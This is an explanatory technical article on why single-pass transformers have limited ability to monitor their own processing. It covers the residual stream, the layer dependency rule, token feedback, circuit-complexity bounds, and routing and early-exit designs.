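# Limits of single-pass transformer computation for self-monitoring

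## How a transformer produces a token, and what monitoring itself would require

Nearly all large language models, including those behind Claude and ChatGPT, are transformers, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A transformer computes each token in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves through the stack in one direction, so a result that first appears in a deep layer comes too late to change what the shallower layers have already done. This matters for self-monitoring, in which a model would track its own processing and adjust it. For example, the model would detect that it had failed to recall a fact and decline to answer instead of making something up.

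*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a case of this kind. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, the model apologised and declined to name one.

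The two replies differ from the first word. One begins "One notable paper", the other "I apologize", and a model that has emitted "One" is largely committed to naming something. The best evidence for choosing between these openings would be whether the model has recalled a title, but the title comes several words later, and the model may not have retrieved it when it starts to write. Lindsey and colleagues traced the choice largely to parts of the network that respond to a familiar name, and a model can recognise a name without recalling a paper to cite. In O'Reilly's podcast interview *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*, Ameisen, who works on this research at Anthropic, compared the situation to being sure that you know an actor's name but being unable to produce it. A person will usually admit this, but Ameisen said that the models sometimes fail to catch themselves "early enough".

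### From the prompt to the next token

The model first splits its input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which may have around 100,000 entries. For the token at each position in the sequence, it then looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents that token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a 32-layer model whose embeddings each have 4,096 numbers.

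The layers then revise these lists. Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions: each position issues a query, the layer compares it with a key at that position and at every earlier one, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value (a third vector) it copies across. Attention never looks ahead, which is what makes the model "decoder-only" in the field's jargon. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Both add their output to what was there before:

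$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a_i^{\ell}$ and $f_i^{\ell}$ are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward part. Depth means the layer number $\ell$, counted from the input. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, a view of transformers that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). According to a proposition in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only channel through which the components of a standard transformer pass information, across both layers and positions. A component can therefore respond to a fact about the model's own processing only if an earlier component has written that fact, in some form, into the stream.

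After the last layer $L$, the model turns the hidden state at the final position $n$ into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_n^{L})\big)$$

where LN rescales the state, the "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ gives each token a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The final position does this job because it is the only one from which attention can reach the whole text. One such run, from input to distribution, is a forward pass. For the Karpathy question it yields some probability for "One", some for "I", and some for everything else in the vocabulary. A sampling routine then draws one token (or simply takes the likeliest), appends it to the text, and the network runs again.

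A transformer uses the same network to read a prompt and to write a reply, but it can process the prompt's tokens in parallel. Because they are all known in advance, it can compute the first layer for every position at once, then the second layer, and so on. It must generate the reply one token at a time, because each token has to be sampled before it can enter the network. To avoid recomputing the whole text at each step, the software stores each layer's keys and values for all earlier positions in the KV cache, and later positions read them through attention. Later tokens cannot change these entries, so the cache saves work without affecting the result. For the same reason, a model that reads a finished answer as part of its prompt arrives at the same hidden states as one that has just generated that answer, and some of the experiments below depend on this.

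Only the drawn token passes from the last layer back to the first. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) puts the capacity of this route at about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000, since $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$. This is far less information than the thousands of numbers in a deep hidden state can hold. If the last layers held a strong indication that recall had failed, but the sampling routine still drew "One", the first layer at the next position would receive only "One", without that indication.

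### Monitoring and control

The vocabulary of self-monitoring comes from the psychology of memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides a cognitive system into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta level. Control is the flow downwards, through which the meta level starts, continues or stops a process at the object level. Control depends on monitoring for information, and monitoring has no effect without control, which Nelson and Narens illustrate with "a time traveller who isn't allowed to affect history".

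In a language model, monitoring means forming an estimate of the model's own processing, and control means changing that processing because of the estimate. Neither definition requires consciousness or an accurate estimate. Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own memory as error-prone data, and stressed that a system may control itself using a distorted estimate of its own state. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Gani and colleagues find no agreed definition of metacognition, and note that many authors use the word more loosely, for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output.

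Nelson and Narens were puzzled by something rather like the Karpathy case. Experiments in the 1970s had shown that people can correctly report not knowing something faster than they could have searched their memory for it. Nelson and Narens proposed that a rapid feeling of knowing comes first, perhaps based on whether the person remembers having met the material before, and determines whether a search begins at all. So people also rely on a stand-in for a result they do not yet have, but any search that follows tests it. If the search finds nothing, the person judges again whether to continue, and can give up without answering. A transformer cannot go back to its earlier layers in this way during a forward pass.

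Some evidence, of varying strength, suggests that current models can monitor their own answers without using the result to control their behavior. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models by letting them keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal rate was 39.4 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, the largest gap of any model. On a separate task that let it ask for a hint before answering, it answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli interprets this as monitoring without regulation, but the scoring makes the second figure weaker evidence than it appears. A correct direct answer received full credit, an answer with a hint half, and declining a quarter, so answering directly gave a higher expected score whenever the model's chance of being right was above one half. Sonnet's score of 0.910 implies that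 it was right on about nine items in ten, so asking for a hint would have helped it on perhaps half a dozen of the 72 items.

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for a confidence score before and after solving each problem. Both scores predicted correctness, but the amount of reasoning the models spent on a problem did not consistently follow them. The researchers then built an outside program that used Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores to decide whether to accept an answer or order another attempt. Accuracy over 1,859 questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9% with no change to the model. Some of this gain must come from making more attempts (2.4 per question on average). But a comparison method that always made four attempts and combined them reached only 53.7%, at nearly twice the cost, so the confidence scores were also useful once a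 program acted on them.

The separation is also incomplete, at least for some decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports interventions in which a model's internal confidence governs whether it abstains from answering.

Self-monitoring is useful only if the model forms its estimate while there is still a decision the estimate can change. Suppose a model has 60 layers, and evidence of failed recall appears at layer 40, at the position where the reply is about to start. Layers 41 to 60 can still lower the probability of "One" and raise that of "I", because the first word isn't chosen until the end of the pass. They cannot change what the first 40 layers attended to or looked up at that position. If the evidence instead appears three words into the reply, the first word is fixed too. The model can then only change course mid-sentence, which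 leaves the false start in the text.

### Early in depth and early in the sequence

"Early enough" can therefore mean two things. A signal is early in depth if it appears in a shallow layer, with many layers still to come. It is early in the sequence if it appears at a position before the decision. For example, what a deep layer computes at the word "Karpathy" in the prompt is early in the sequence, because the reply has not begun, but late in depth. At later positions, only layers deeper than the one that computed it can read it through attention, so whether the signal comes in time depends on which layer makes the decision.

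In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model forms the confidence it states when asked for it, or automatically as it finishes the answer. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and showed it trivia questions with its own answers. Each answer was followed by a line break and, later, a colon after which the model had to state its confidence. They added a vector associated with high or low confidence to the hidden state at one position and one layer at a time. This shifted the stated confidence most in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon, well before the final layer, layer 61. This suggests that the model forms an assessment just after the answer, stores it, and retrieves it when asked for its confidence.

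The same intervention had no effect at the last position before the answer, or on the answer's first token. So this signal appears at a moderate depth and late in the sequence, in time to inform a rating of the answer but too late to inform the decision to give one. Models may still have other signals beforehand, since this null result covers only one kind of vector at one position. *Do I Know This Entity?* identifies internal directions that mark whether a model recognises the person or film in question. However, recognising an entity is different evidence from assessing a finished answer, and the Karpathy case shows how far recognition can mislead.

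### Finding where a signal is

Claims about which layer holds a signal rest mostly on two techniques. One is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the hidden states from one layer and position to predict some property, such as whether the model's answer will be correct. If the probe predicts the property accurately, the information is present at that point, but the model may not use it.

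Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. Researchers replace a hidden state, or the output of one component, with its counterpart from another run and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Kumaran and colleagues first replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which lowered Gemma's stated confidence to the lowest class. They then restored the original state at a single position and layer. Restoring it at the line break recovered part of the lost confidence, with the largest recovery at layer 25, but restoring it one token later recovered almost none. A probe alone can support a claim about monitoring, but a claim about control needs this kind of intervention.

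Researchers often score such signals by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 is perfect. Gemma's stated confidence reached 0.71, so a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one about 71% of the time. AUROC measures only ranking. Nelson and Narens distinguished this relative accuracy from absolute accuracy, which is how closely confidence matches actual performance. A model that reported 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one would score 1 and still be far too confident in its wrong answers.

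Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives a late signal more positions at which to take effect. But as Kumaran and colleagues point out, the decision to backtrack in such a chain must itself come from signals inside a forward pass, so the difficulty remains. When a transformer makes a decision at a given position and layer, such as where to attend or whether to begin a refusal, what information about its own processing can have reached that point? If the best evidence forms only in a deeper layer or at a later position, what does the model use instead, and how well does that work?

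## Which computations can influence which others

What information can have reached a given position and layer follows from the inputs that each layer takes. Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, write a whole layer, attention and feed-forward part together, as a single function. With $B_\ell$ standing for layer $\ell$, the hidden state at position $i$ is

$$h_i^{\ell} = B_\ell\big(h_i^{\ell-1};\; h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_{i-1}^{\ell-1}\big)$$

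where $h_i^0$ is the embedding of token $i$. Every input on the right comes from layer $\ell-1$, and none comes from a position after $i$. This is enough to fix a rule for the whole network. Within a forward pass, the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ can affect the hidden state at position $j$ after layer $m$ only if

$$j \ge i \quad \text{and} \quad m > \ell .$$

This follows from the equation, which computes $h_j^m$ from states at layer $m-1$, at positions 1 to $j$. It computes each of those from states at layer $m-2$, at the same position or an earlier one. Each step back lowers the layer number by one and never moves to a later position, so everything that goes into $h_j^m$ lies in a shallower layer, at position $j$ or before. Conversely, any state at a layer $\ell < m$ and a position no later than $j$ is reached after $m-\ell$ steps back, so the architecture allows it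 to influence $h_j^m$. Whether it does in a particular model depends on the parameters, since attention may give that position almost no weight.

Take a sequence of three tokens and a model with four layers. Suppose that a signal, say an indication that recall has failed, first appears at position 1 after layer 3. Three of the twelve cells can receive it:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
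|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | can receive it | can receive it | can receive it |
| Layer 3 | **signal appears** | no | no |
| Layer 2 | no | no | no |
| Layer 1 | no | no | no |

Each entry follows from the equation. All three states in the top row take $h_1^3$ as an input: $h_1^4 = B_4(h_1^3)$, $h_2^4 = B_4(h_2^3; h_1^3)$ and $h_3^4 = B_4(h_3^3; h_1^3, h_2^3)$. In the row below, $h_2^3 = B_3(h_2^2; h_1^2)$ and $h_3^3$ use position 1's state from layer 2, before the signal appeared. Layers 1 and 2 use even shallower states. If the signal had appeared after layer 1 instead, it could have reached nine cells, in layers 2 to 4 at all three positions. With $n$ positions and $L$ layers, a signal that appears at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ can reach $(n-i+1)(L-\ell)$ cells.

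In the earlier example of a 60-layer model, the signal from layer 40 therefore never reaches the first 40 layers at any later position.

The rule counts whole layers. Within a layer, attention runs before the feed-forward part, so the feed-forward part can use what attention has just retrieved for the same position. The choice of where to attend, however, depends only on states from the previous layer.

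The rule does allow deeper layers at later positions to use the vectors the model computed at earlier positions, not just the words. A language model therefore has some access to its own earlier internal states. For example, Kumaran and colleagues traced the confidence signal in Gemma from the line break to deeper layers at the later colon.

### Finished results that shallow layers cannot read

This arrangement looks wasteful during generation. Every layer has finished processing the previous token before the first layer starts on a new one, and the results are still in memory. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) pointed out early on, in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, that a transformer builds its most abstract representations in its deepest layers but does not use them when it starts on the next token.

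This is because attention connects positions only at the same depth, as Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) put it. At position 101, attention in layer 5 reads only the keys and values that layer 5 computed at positions 1 to 101 from the states after layer 4. The KV cache also holds the keys and values that layer 41 computed from the states after layer 40, but only layer 41 reads them.

In a single pass, a token's shallow layers logically cannot use that token's own deep states. Layer 40 depends on the output of layer 5, so layer 5 cannot also depend on the output of layer 40. Tang and Lu point out that the only way around this circular dependency is to run the layers again on the same token. An engineer could connect the deep states of earlier tokens to the shallow layers of the next token without creating such a dependency.

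Standard transformers lack that connection largely because of how developers train them. In training, the whole text is known in advance, so the hardware can process all positions in parallel, as it does with a prompt. A 60-layer model can therefore process an 8,000-token text in 60 successive steps. If layer 1 at each position had to wait for layer 60 at the previous position, the same text would take 480,000 successive steps (8,000 × 60). Tang and Lu suggest that training on all positions in parallel probably requires a fixed depth for every token. Designs that add the connection must give up some of this parallelism or approximate the result.

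A deep layer can repair a shallow layer's mistake at its own position, because the residual stream is a sum and the deep layer can add a vector that cancels what the shallow layer wrote. But *Write Back the Δ* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) observes that what a layer adds affects only the computation downstream of it. Suppose that a model establishes only in layer 10 that "bank" in a prompt means a riverbank. At every later position, layers 11 and up can read the corrected state, but layers 1 to 10 still read keys and values from before the correction. The same would hold if a deep layer detected an error in the model's own reasoning.

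### The route through the emitted token

The one exception to the rule is token feedback. Tirosh and colleagues write it as a chain:

$$h_i^{L} \to p_i \to x_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^{0}$$

Here $p_i$ is the distribution over the next token and $x_{i+1}$ is the token drawn from it. In the grid of three positions and four layers, if the model itself generated the token at position 2, the signal at position 1, layer 3 can pass through layer 4 and influence the choice of that token. Through the token's embedding, it can then reach every layer at positions 2 and 3. This brings the number of cells it can reach from three to nine. The only cells it still cannot reach are layers 1 and 2 at position 1.

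This route is wide in its reach and narrow in what it can carry. If $s$ is the signal and $\mathcal{V}$ the vocabulary, information theory gives

$$I(s; x_{i+1}) \le H(x_{i+1}) \le \log_2 |\mathcal{V}|$$

where $I$ is the information that the token carries about the signal and $H$ is the entropy of the token, a measure of how unpredictable it is. For 100,000 tokens this gives the limit of about 17 bits mentioned earlier. For comparison, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many (though much of that capacity surely goes unused).

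A token carries the maximum amount of information only if every entry in the vocabulary is equally likely, and this never happens in ordinary text. If the only plausible openings for a reply are "One" and "I", the choice between them carries at most one bit. If their probabilities are 90% and 10%, it carries at most 0.47 bits on average. The token also has to serve as the next word of the reply. A model has no spare symbol for "recall has failed", so it can pass on that information only by writing text that the reader also sees.

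This implies a prediction that activation patching could check. If researchers alter the state after layer 40 at position $i$ and the sampling routine still draws the same token, the first 40 layers at position $i+1$ will produce exactly the same numbers as before. Any difference must begin in layer 41 or deeper.

Token feedback does not exist inside a fixed prompt. While a model reads a 2,000-token prompt, its last layer could produce a prediction at each position, but the software uses only the prediction at the final position because the prompt already supplies every earlier token. Nothing that the deep layers work out about the question can therefore reach the shallow layers anywhere in the prompt, including at the final position, where the model chooses the first word of its reply. In the Karpathy case, the dependency rule applied without exception to the pass that produced "One". The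 model's deep states could influence its shallow layers only after that word, and only through it.

### Why training does not break the rule

Training seems at first to send information the other way. After each batch of text, the training procedure measures the error in the model's predictions and works out how a small change to each weight would have altered it. These quantities, the gradients, travel backwards through the network:

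$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i^{\ell}} = \sum_{j \ge i} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j^{\ell+1}} \, \frac{\partial h_j^{\ell+1}}{\partial h_i^{\ell}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error, and the equation applies to every layer below the last. The gradient at a shallow layer is the sum of contributions from the next layer up, at the same position and all later ones. An error measured at the last layer, hundreds of tokens later, can therefore change the weights of layer 1. In reinforcement learning, the reward also affects the weights of every layer, even though it arrives only after the model has finished its reply.

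But this influence runs from one pass to later passes. The outcome on one example changes the weights the model uses to process the next example, but not the states that the shallow layers have already computed. Once training ends, the weights stay the same for every input, and what a shallow layer computes depends only on those weights and the text so far.

A shallow layer can therefore learn to predict a late signal, though it cannot receive it. Suppose that for nine out of ten famous researchers, a model can recall a paper they wrote, and that recall takes 40 layers. If training penalises invented titles, layer 10 may learn to treat a famous name as a reason to answer, which is right nine times in ten. For the tenth researcher, the deep layers fail to retrieve a paper, but that result cannot reach layer 10 during the pass. Layer 10 can predict the failure only if the question contains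 a distinguishing feature, such as an unusual field of research, that the first ten layers can detect.

In principle, the shallow layers could predict perfectly whether recall will succeed. The text up to position $i$ determines every hidden state up to that position, including the deep ones. The shallow states must differ between a question on which recall will succeed and one on which it will fail, because otherwise all later layers would produce the same result for both. But the shallow layers may lack the computation needed to make that difference usable. If a signal depends on words the model has not yet written, and the sampling routine draws those words at random, no layer can determine in advance which they will be, however much computation it does.

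### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

The dependency rule also limits how many steps a model can carry out in sequence. Suppose a model reads a list of instructions and keeps a running result. If the result of the first instruction is available after layer $\ell$, the model can combine it with the second instruction in layer $\ell+1$ at the earliest, and combine that updated result with the third in layer $\ell+2$ at the earliest. Each update moves the result up by at least one layer, so the model runs out of layers after at most $L$ updates.

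Fan and colleagues tested this with short programs of 100 statements that set, raised or lowered three variables, sometimes only if another variable had a certain value. A four-layer transformer reached 33.7% accuracy, and an eight-layer one reached 47.4%. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a single internal state at every token, reached 82.8%. With five variables, the LSTM fell to 32.1%, which the researchers attributed to its having to store all the values in one vector. So the LSTM's unlimited sequential steps came with a memory limit that transformers do not have.

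However, a cleverer method than working through a list one item at a time may need far fewer layers. To show that no method works, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. The gates may include threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a set value. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length.

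William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that circuits of this kind can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, under certain limits on numerical precision. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) places this result in a series of proofs that began in 2022 with a simplified form of attention and later covered the softmax attention of real models. Roughly, the simulation works because attention computes weighted averages, and threshold circuits can do the required sums and divisions in constant depth. A fixed transformer therefore cannot solve a problem outside TC⁰ in a single pass once the input is long enough.

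The standard example of such a problem is the composition of permutations of five elements, known as S5. A permutation is a rearrangement, and five elements have 120 of them. The model receives a starting arrangement $s_0$ and a list of rearrangements $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and must give the arrangement that results:

$$s_N = a_N \circ \cdots \circ a_1 \circ s_0$$

Five cups stand in a row, A B C D E. Swapping the first two and then moving the last cup to the front gives E B A C D. The same two moves in the opposite order give A E B C D, so counting how often each move occurs isn't enough to determine the final order. A person can find it by following the cups move by move, and a simple machine with 120 internal states can do the same for any number of moves.

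A circuit can take fewer sequential steps by merging neighbouring moves, since any two combine into a single permutation. It merges 64 moves into 32, then 16, and so on, reaching the answer in six rounds. Doubling the list adds one round. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) explains, for a closely related set of permutations, that the depth of such a tree of merges grows with the logarithm of the length. The task is therefore in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits with logarithmic depth, polynomial size and a limited number of inputs per gate can solve.

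In 1986 David Barrington proved that tasks of this type are among the hardest in NC¹, because every other problem in the class reduces to them. His result applies to every fixed group of operations that is "non-solvable", which roughly means that it can't be broken down into stages in which order doesn't matter. Five is the smallest number of elements whose permutations form such a group. If TC⁰ circuits could solve the S5 task, they could solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal.

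The impossibility result for transformers depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes this as widely believed but unproven, and Altabaa and colleagues still treated it as a conjecture in October 2026. It is hard to prove because nobody has had a method for showing that a problem needs more than TC⁰. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), strong lower bounds have been hard to prove even for threshold circuits of depth three. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹.

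Small experiments agree with the theory. Tirosh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2 million parameters on S5 lists of up to 16 moves. The models solved lists of up to six moves but were at chance from twelve moves on, and eight times as much training did not help substantially. Such failures can also have other causes. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, lies within TC⁰, so the circuit bound doesn't exclude it. Yet Altabaa and colleagues found that their transformers could not fit even the training data for this task, and they attribute this to the difficulty of finding a solution by training.

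The theorem has limited relevance to self-monitoring because it concerns what happens as the input grows without limit. It does not show that a particual 60-layer model fails on a list of 64 moves, which would take only six rounds of merging. Checking whether recall has succeeded does not obviously require a chain of steps that grows with the length of the text, and might need only two or three layers. The problem would then be that those layers come after the decision, which adding more layers on top would not fix. Depth limits of the S5 kind are more likely to matter when a model must track its own state over a long text, for example which of its assumptions still hold after a series of interdependent revisions.

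### From the wiring to behaviour

It is tempting to go straight from the dependency rule to the conclusion that transformers cannot monitor themselves well. That conclusion needs four separate claims:

1. Within a forward pass, no path leads from a deep layer back to a shallower one.
2. The signal that an early decision needs is not already available, in usable form, where the model makes that decision.
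3. The lack of the signal makes the model's behaviour worse.
4. Adding a path from deep to shallow layers would repair the damage.

The architecture guarantees only that some computations have no path to others. This holds for every standard transformer, whatever its size or training, and no experiment could overturn it.

Researchers have to measure, for each model and decision, whether the shallow layers already carry a usable signal. The text determines the deep states, so the shallow layers always contain the information needed to predict them well, and training encourages such predictions. If a probe predicted failed recall as well from layer 10 as from layer 40, that would show that the late signal adds little. Much worse predictions from layer 10 would suggest a real gap, though a more powerful probe might still close it.

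Such a gap may be harmless. The shallow decision may hardly depend on the missing information, or the remaining layers may compensate before the model emits a token. A model can also behave badly when no information is missing. For example, the models that Cao and colleagues tested could state their confidence before the work began, yet they failed to match their reasoning effort to it. The lack of a path from deep to shallow layers does not obviously explain that failure.

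Even where the missing signal does cause harm, adding a connection may not fix the problem. The model would have to learn to use the connection, and its training may do little to encourage this. If performance does improve, the improvement may come from the extra computation or parameters that the connection added. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the altered model with an ordinary one of equal size and compute. They would also need to block only the deep signal and check whether the improvement remains, which would show that the signal did not produce it.

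## What attention, expert routing and early exit can take into account

A transformer makes many early decisions in each forward pass, and a missing signal matters more for some of them than for others. The most common decision is where to attend. For position $i$ in layer $\ell$, an attention head computes a query $q_i = W_Q h_i^{\ell-1}$, and for every position $j$ up to $i$ a key $k_j = W_K h_j^{\ell-1}$. The weight it gives to position $j$ is

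$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The head then copies the value vectors in these proportions. As the dependency rule requires, all the inputs come from layer $\ell-1$. The weights also do not depend on the values, since the matrix that produces the values does not appear in the formula. The head selects a position by its key, and only later layers can establish whether the retrieved content was any use.

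Suppose a head in layer 5 serves to find the person "she" refers to, but the model doesn't determine which of two women that is until layer 20. The head in layer 5 can put more attention weight on one woman or split it between them. A head in layer 21 or deeper can select between the women again using the result from layer 20, but fewer layers then remain to use what it retrieves.

Many large models also decide which of their parameters to use. A mixture-of-experts layer has several alternative feed-forward networks (the experts), and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. If $u_i$ is the hidden state after the layer's attention part, the simplest rule is

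$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W_R\, u_i), \qquad e_i = \arg\max_e \, p_{i,e}$$

so each token goes to the expert with the highest probability. The router receives the same state as the experts but none of their outputs. If expert 3 would have supplied a useful fact and expert 7 would not, the router can favour expert 3 only because similar states did better with it in training. The network could run every expert and compare the results, but that would give up the savings that are the reason for having a router.

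### Routers that skip layers

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, used a similar router to decide whether a token goes through a layer at all. The router gives each token a score $r_i = w^\top h_i^{\ell-1}$. The $k$ tokens with the highest scores in the whole text go through the layer, and the others pass it unchanged:

$$h_i^{\ell} = \begin{cases} h_i^{\ell-1} + r_i\, f_i & \text{if } r_i \text{ is among the top } k \\ h_i^{\ell-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

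Here $f_i$ is what the layer's attention and feed-forward parts compute from the selected tokens. In the best configuration, every second layer processed only 256 of 2,048 tokens, or 12.5%. A 220-million-parameter model of this kind slightly outperformed the best ordinary model trained with the same compute, and its training steps were more than 60% faster.

The top-$k$ rule works in training, when the whole text is available. It fails in generation because whether a token's score is among the highest depends on the scores of tokens that have not been generated yet. The router lacks information from later positions in the sequence rather than from later layers.

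Raposo and colleagues tried two substitutes for the top-$k$ rule. One was an extra training objective that pushes the scores of selected tokens above a fixed cut-off and all other scores below it, so that the model can later select tokens by the cut-off alone. This worsened performance on the main objective by about 0.2 to 0.3%. The other was a small separate network that receives the same inputs as the router and predicts whether the token will make the top $k$. They report the accuracy of such predictions as 99% in one place and "upwards of 97%" in another. A predictor that always answered "skip" would be right 87.5% of the time, because that is the share of tokens that skip the layer. The trained predictor therefore removed between three quarters and nine tenths of the errors such a predictor would make. When they switched from the true top-$k$ rule to the trained predictor on 256,000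 unseen texts, performance barely fell.

The task is probably easy because the scores are distributed similarly from one text to the next. A token whose score would put it in the top eighth of most texts will usually be in the top eighth of the current text, whatever tokens come later. So a missing signal can matter very little if the available inputs nearly determine it.

However, the predictor only reproduces the router's ranking, which may be wrong. The router has no access to what the layer would have computed for a token, so it cannot check whether skipping that token was a mistake. It does seem to learn something about which tokens need the layer. Choosing tokens at random gave drastically worse results, and in a preliminary analysis the tokens that went through more layers tended to be those where the model's final prediction was less certain. The router also cannot take into account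 whether later tokens will need to attend to a token. In Mixture-of-Depths, a token that skips a layer has no key there, so later tokens cannot attend to it in that layer. *vSkipper* (2026), a system for running layer-skipping models, avoids this gap by computing keys and values even for tokens that skip.

Later designs differ mainly in when they decide how much computation each token gets. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reuses one block of layers up to a set number of times per token. In one version, a router selects the top $k$ tokens before each repetition, which brings back the dependence on later tokens and requires the same two repairs. In another, the router fixes the number of repetitions for each token at the start. This removes the dependence on later tokens, but the router must estimate a token's difficulty before the repeated layers have processed it.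 *T-LoopFormer* (2026) also sets each token's depth once, from its initial hidden state. Neither *T-LoopFormer* nor the second version of *Mixture-of-Recursions* can add repetitions if a token turns out to be harder than it first appeared.

A router that makes a new decision at each layer has more information to use. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) gates each layer's update based on the current hidden state, and saves 14 to 23% of the operations with a quality loss below 0.5%, though only in character-level models. In *Do Dynamic Routers Need Memory?*, Lin, Wan and Wang (2026) also give the router the token's earlier routing scores and how much the hidden state changed after each decision. All of this information comes from shallower layers, so the dependency rule allows it. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model, their method bypassed 27% of the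 parameters and kept 100.2% of the original performance on average, compared with 61.5% for a version of Mixture-of-Depths that bypassed 25%.

Most of that difference cannot come from the record, because the strongest competitor kept 94.1% without one. Removing the record still lowered performance consistently, most of all in multistep reasoning and code generation, where a layer's usefulness plausibly depends on what the preceding layers have done.

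*SafeDepth* (2026) uses the late signal only during training. For each layer, the training procedure runs both the full computation and a substitute that takes less compute. It rewards the router for choosing branches that keep the model's prediction close to that of a frozen copy that runs every layer. When the model is in use, it computes only the branch the router selects, so there is no full run to compare with.

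### Stopping when the prediction looks settled

Early exit stops the pass at an intermediate layer and emits the token that this layer predicts. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, use the rule

$$x_{i+1} = \arg\max_x \, p(x \mid h_i^{\ell}) \quad \text{for the first layer } \ell \text{ with } c_i^{\ell} \ge \lambda$$

where $c_i^{\ell}$ is a confidence score and $\lambda$ a threshold. If no layer reaches the threshold, the last layer decides. Ideally the model would stop at the first layer whose preferred token is also the last layer's. But it can only know that by running the last layer, so the confidence score has to stand in for this agreement.

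Schuster and colleagues compared three scores: the gap between the two highest token probabilities, the output of a small classifier trained on the hidden state, and the similarity between the current hidden state and the previous layer's. They also built an oracle, a rule that uses information a real system would lack. It ran all eight layers of a small model and then picked the first one that agreed with the last. The table gives the average number of layers each rule used per token.

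| Stopping rule | Summarisation | Translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gap between top two probabilities | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| Trained classifier | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 |
| Similarity to previous layer | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |

For the three scores, the researchers set the threshold so that, with 95% probability, the text would differ from the full model's by no more than 0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The oracle's summaries scored 38.24 on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, almost the same as the full model's 38.32. In summarisation, the best of the three scores needed nearly four times as many layers as the oracle, which has perfect knowledge of the last layer. Part of this difference comes from the caution built into the guarantee, since raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.25 reduced the layers needed by the probability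 gap to 2.62.

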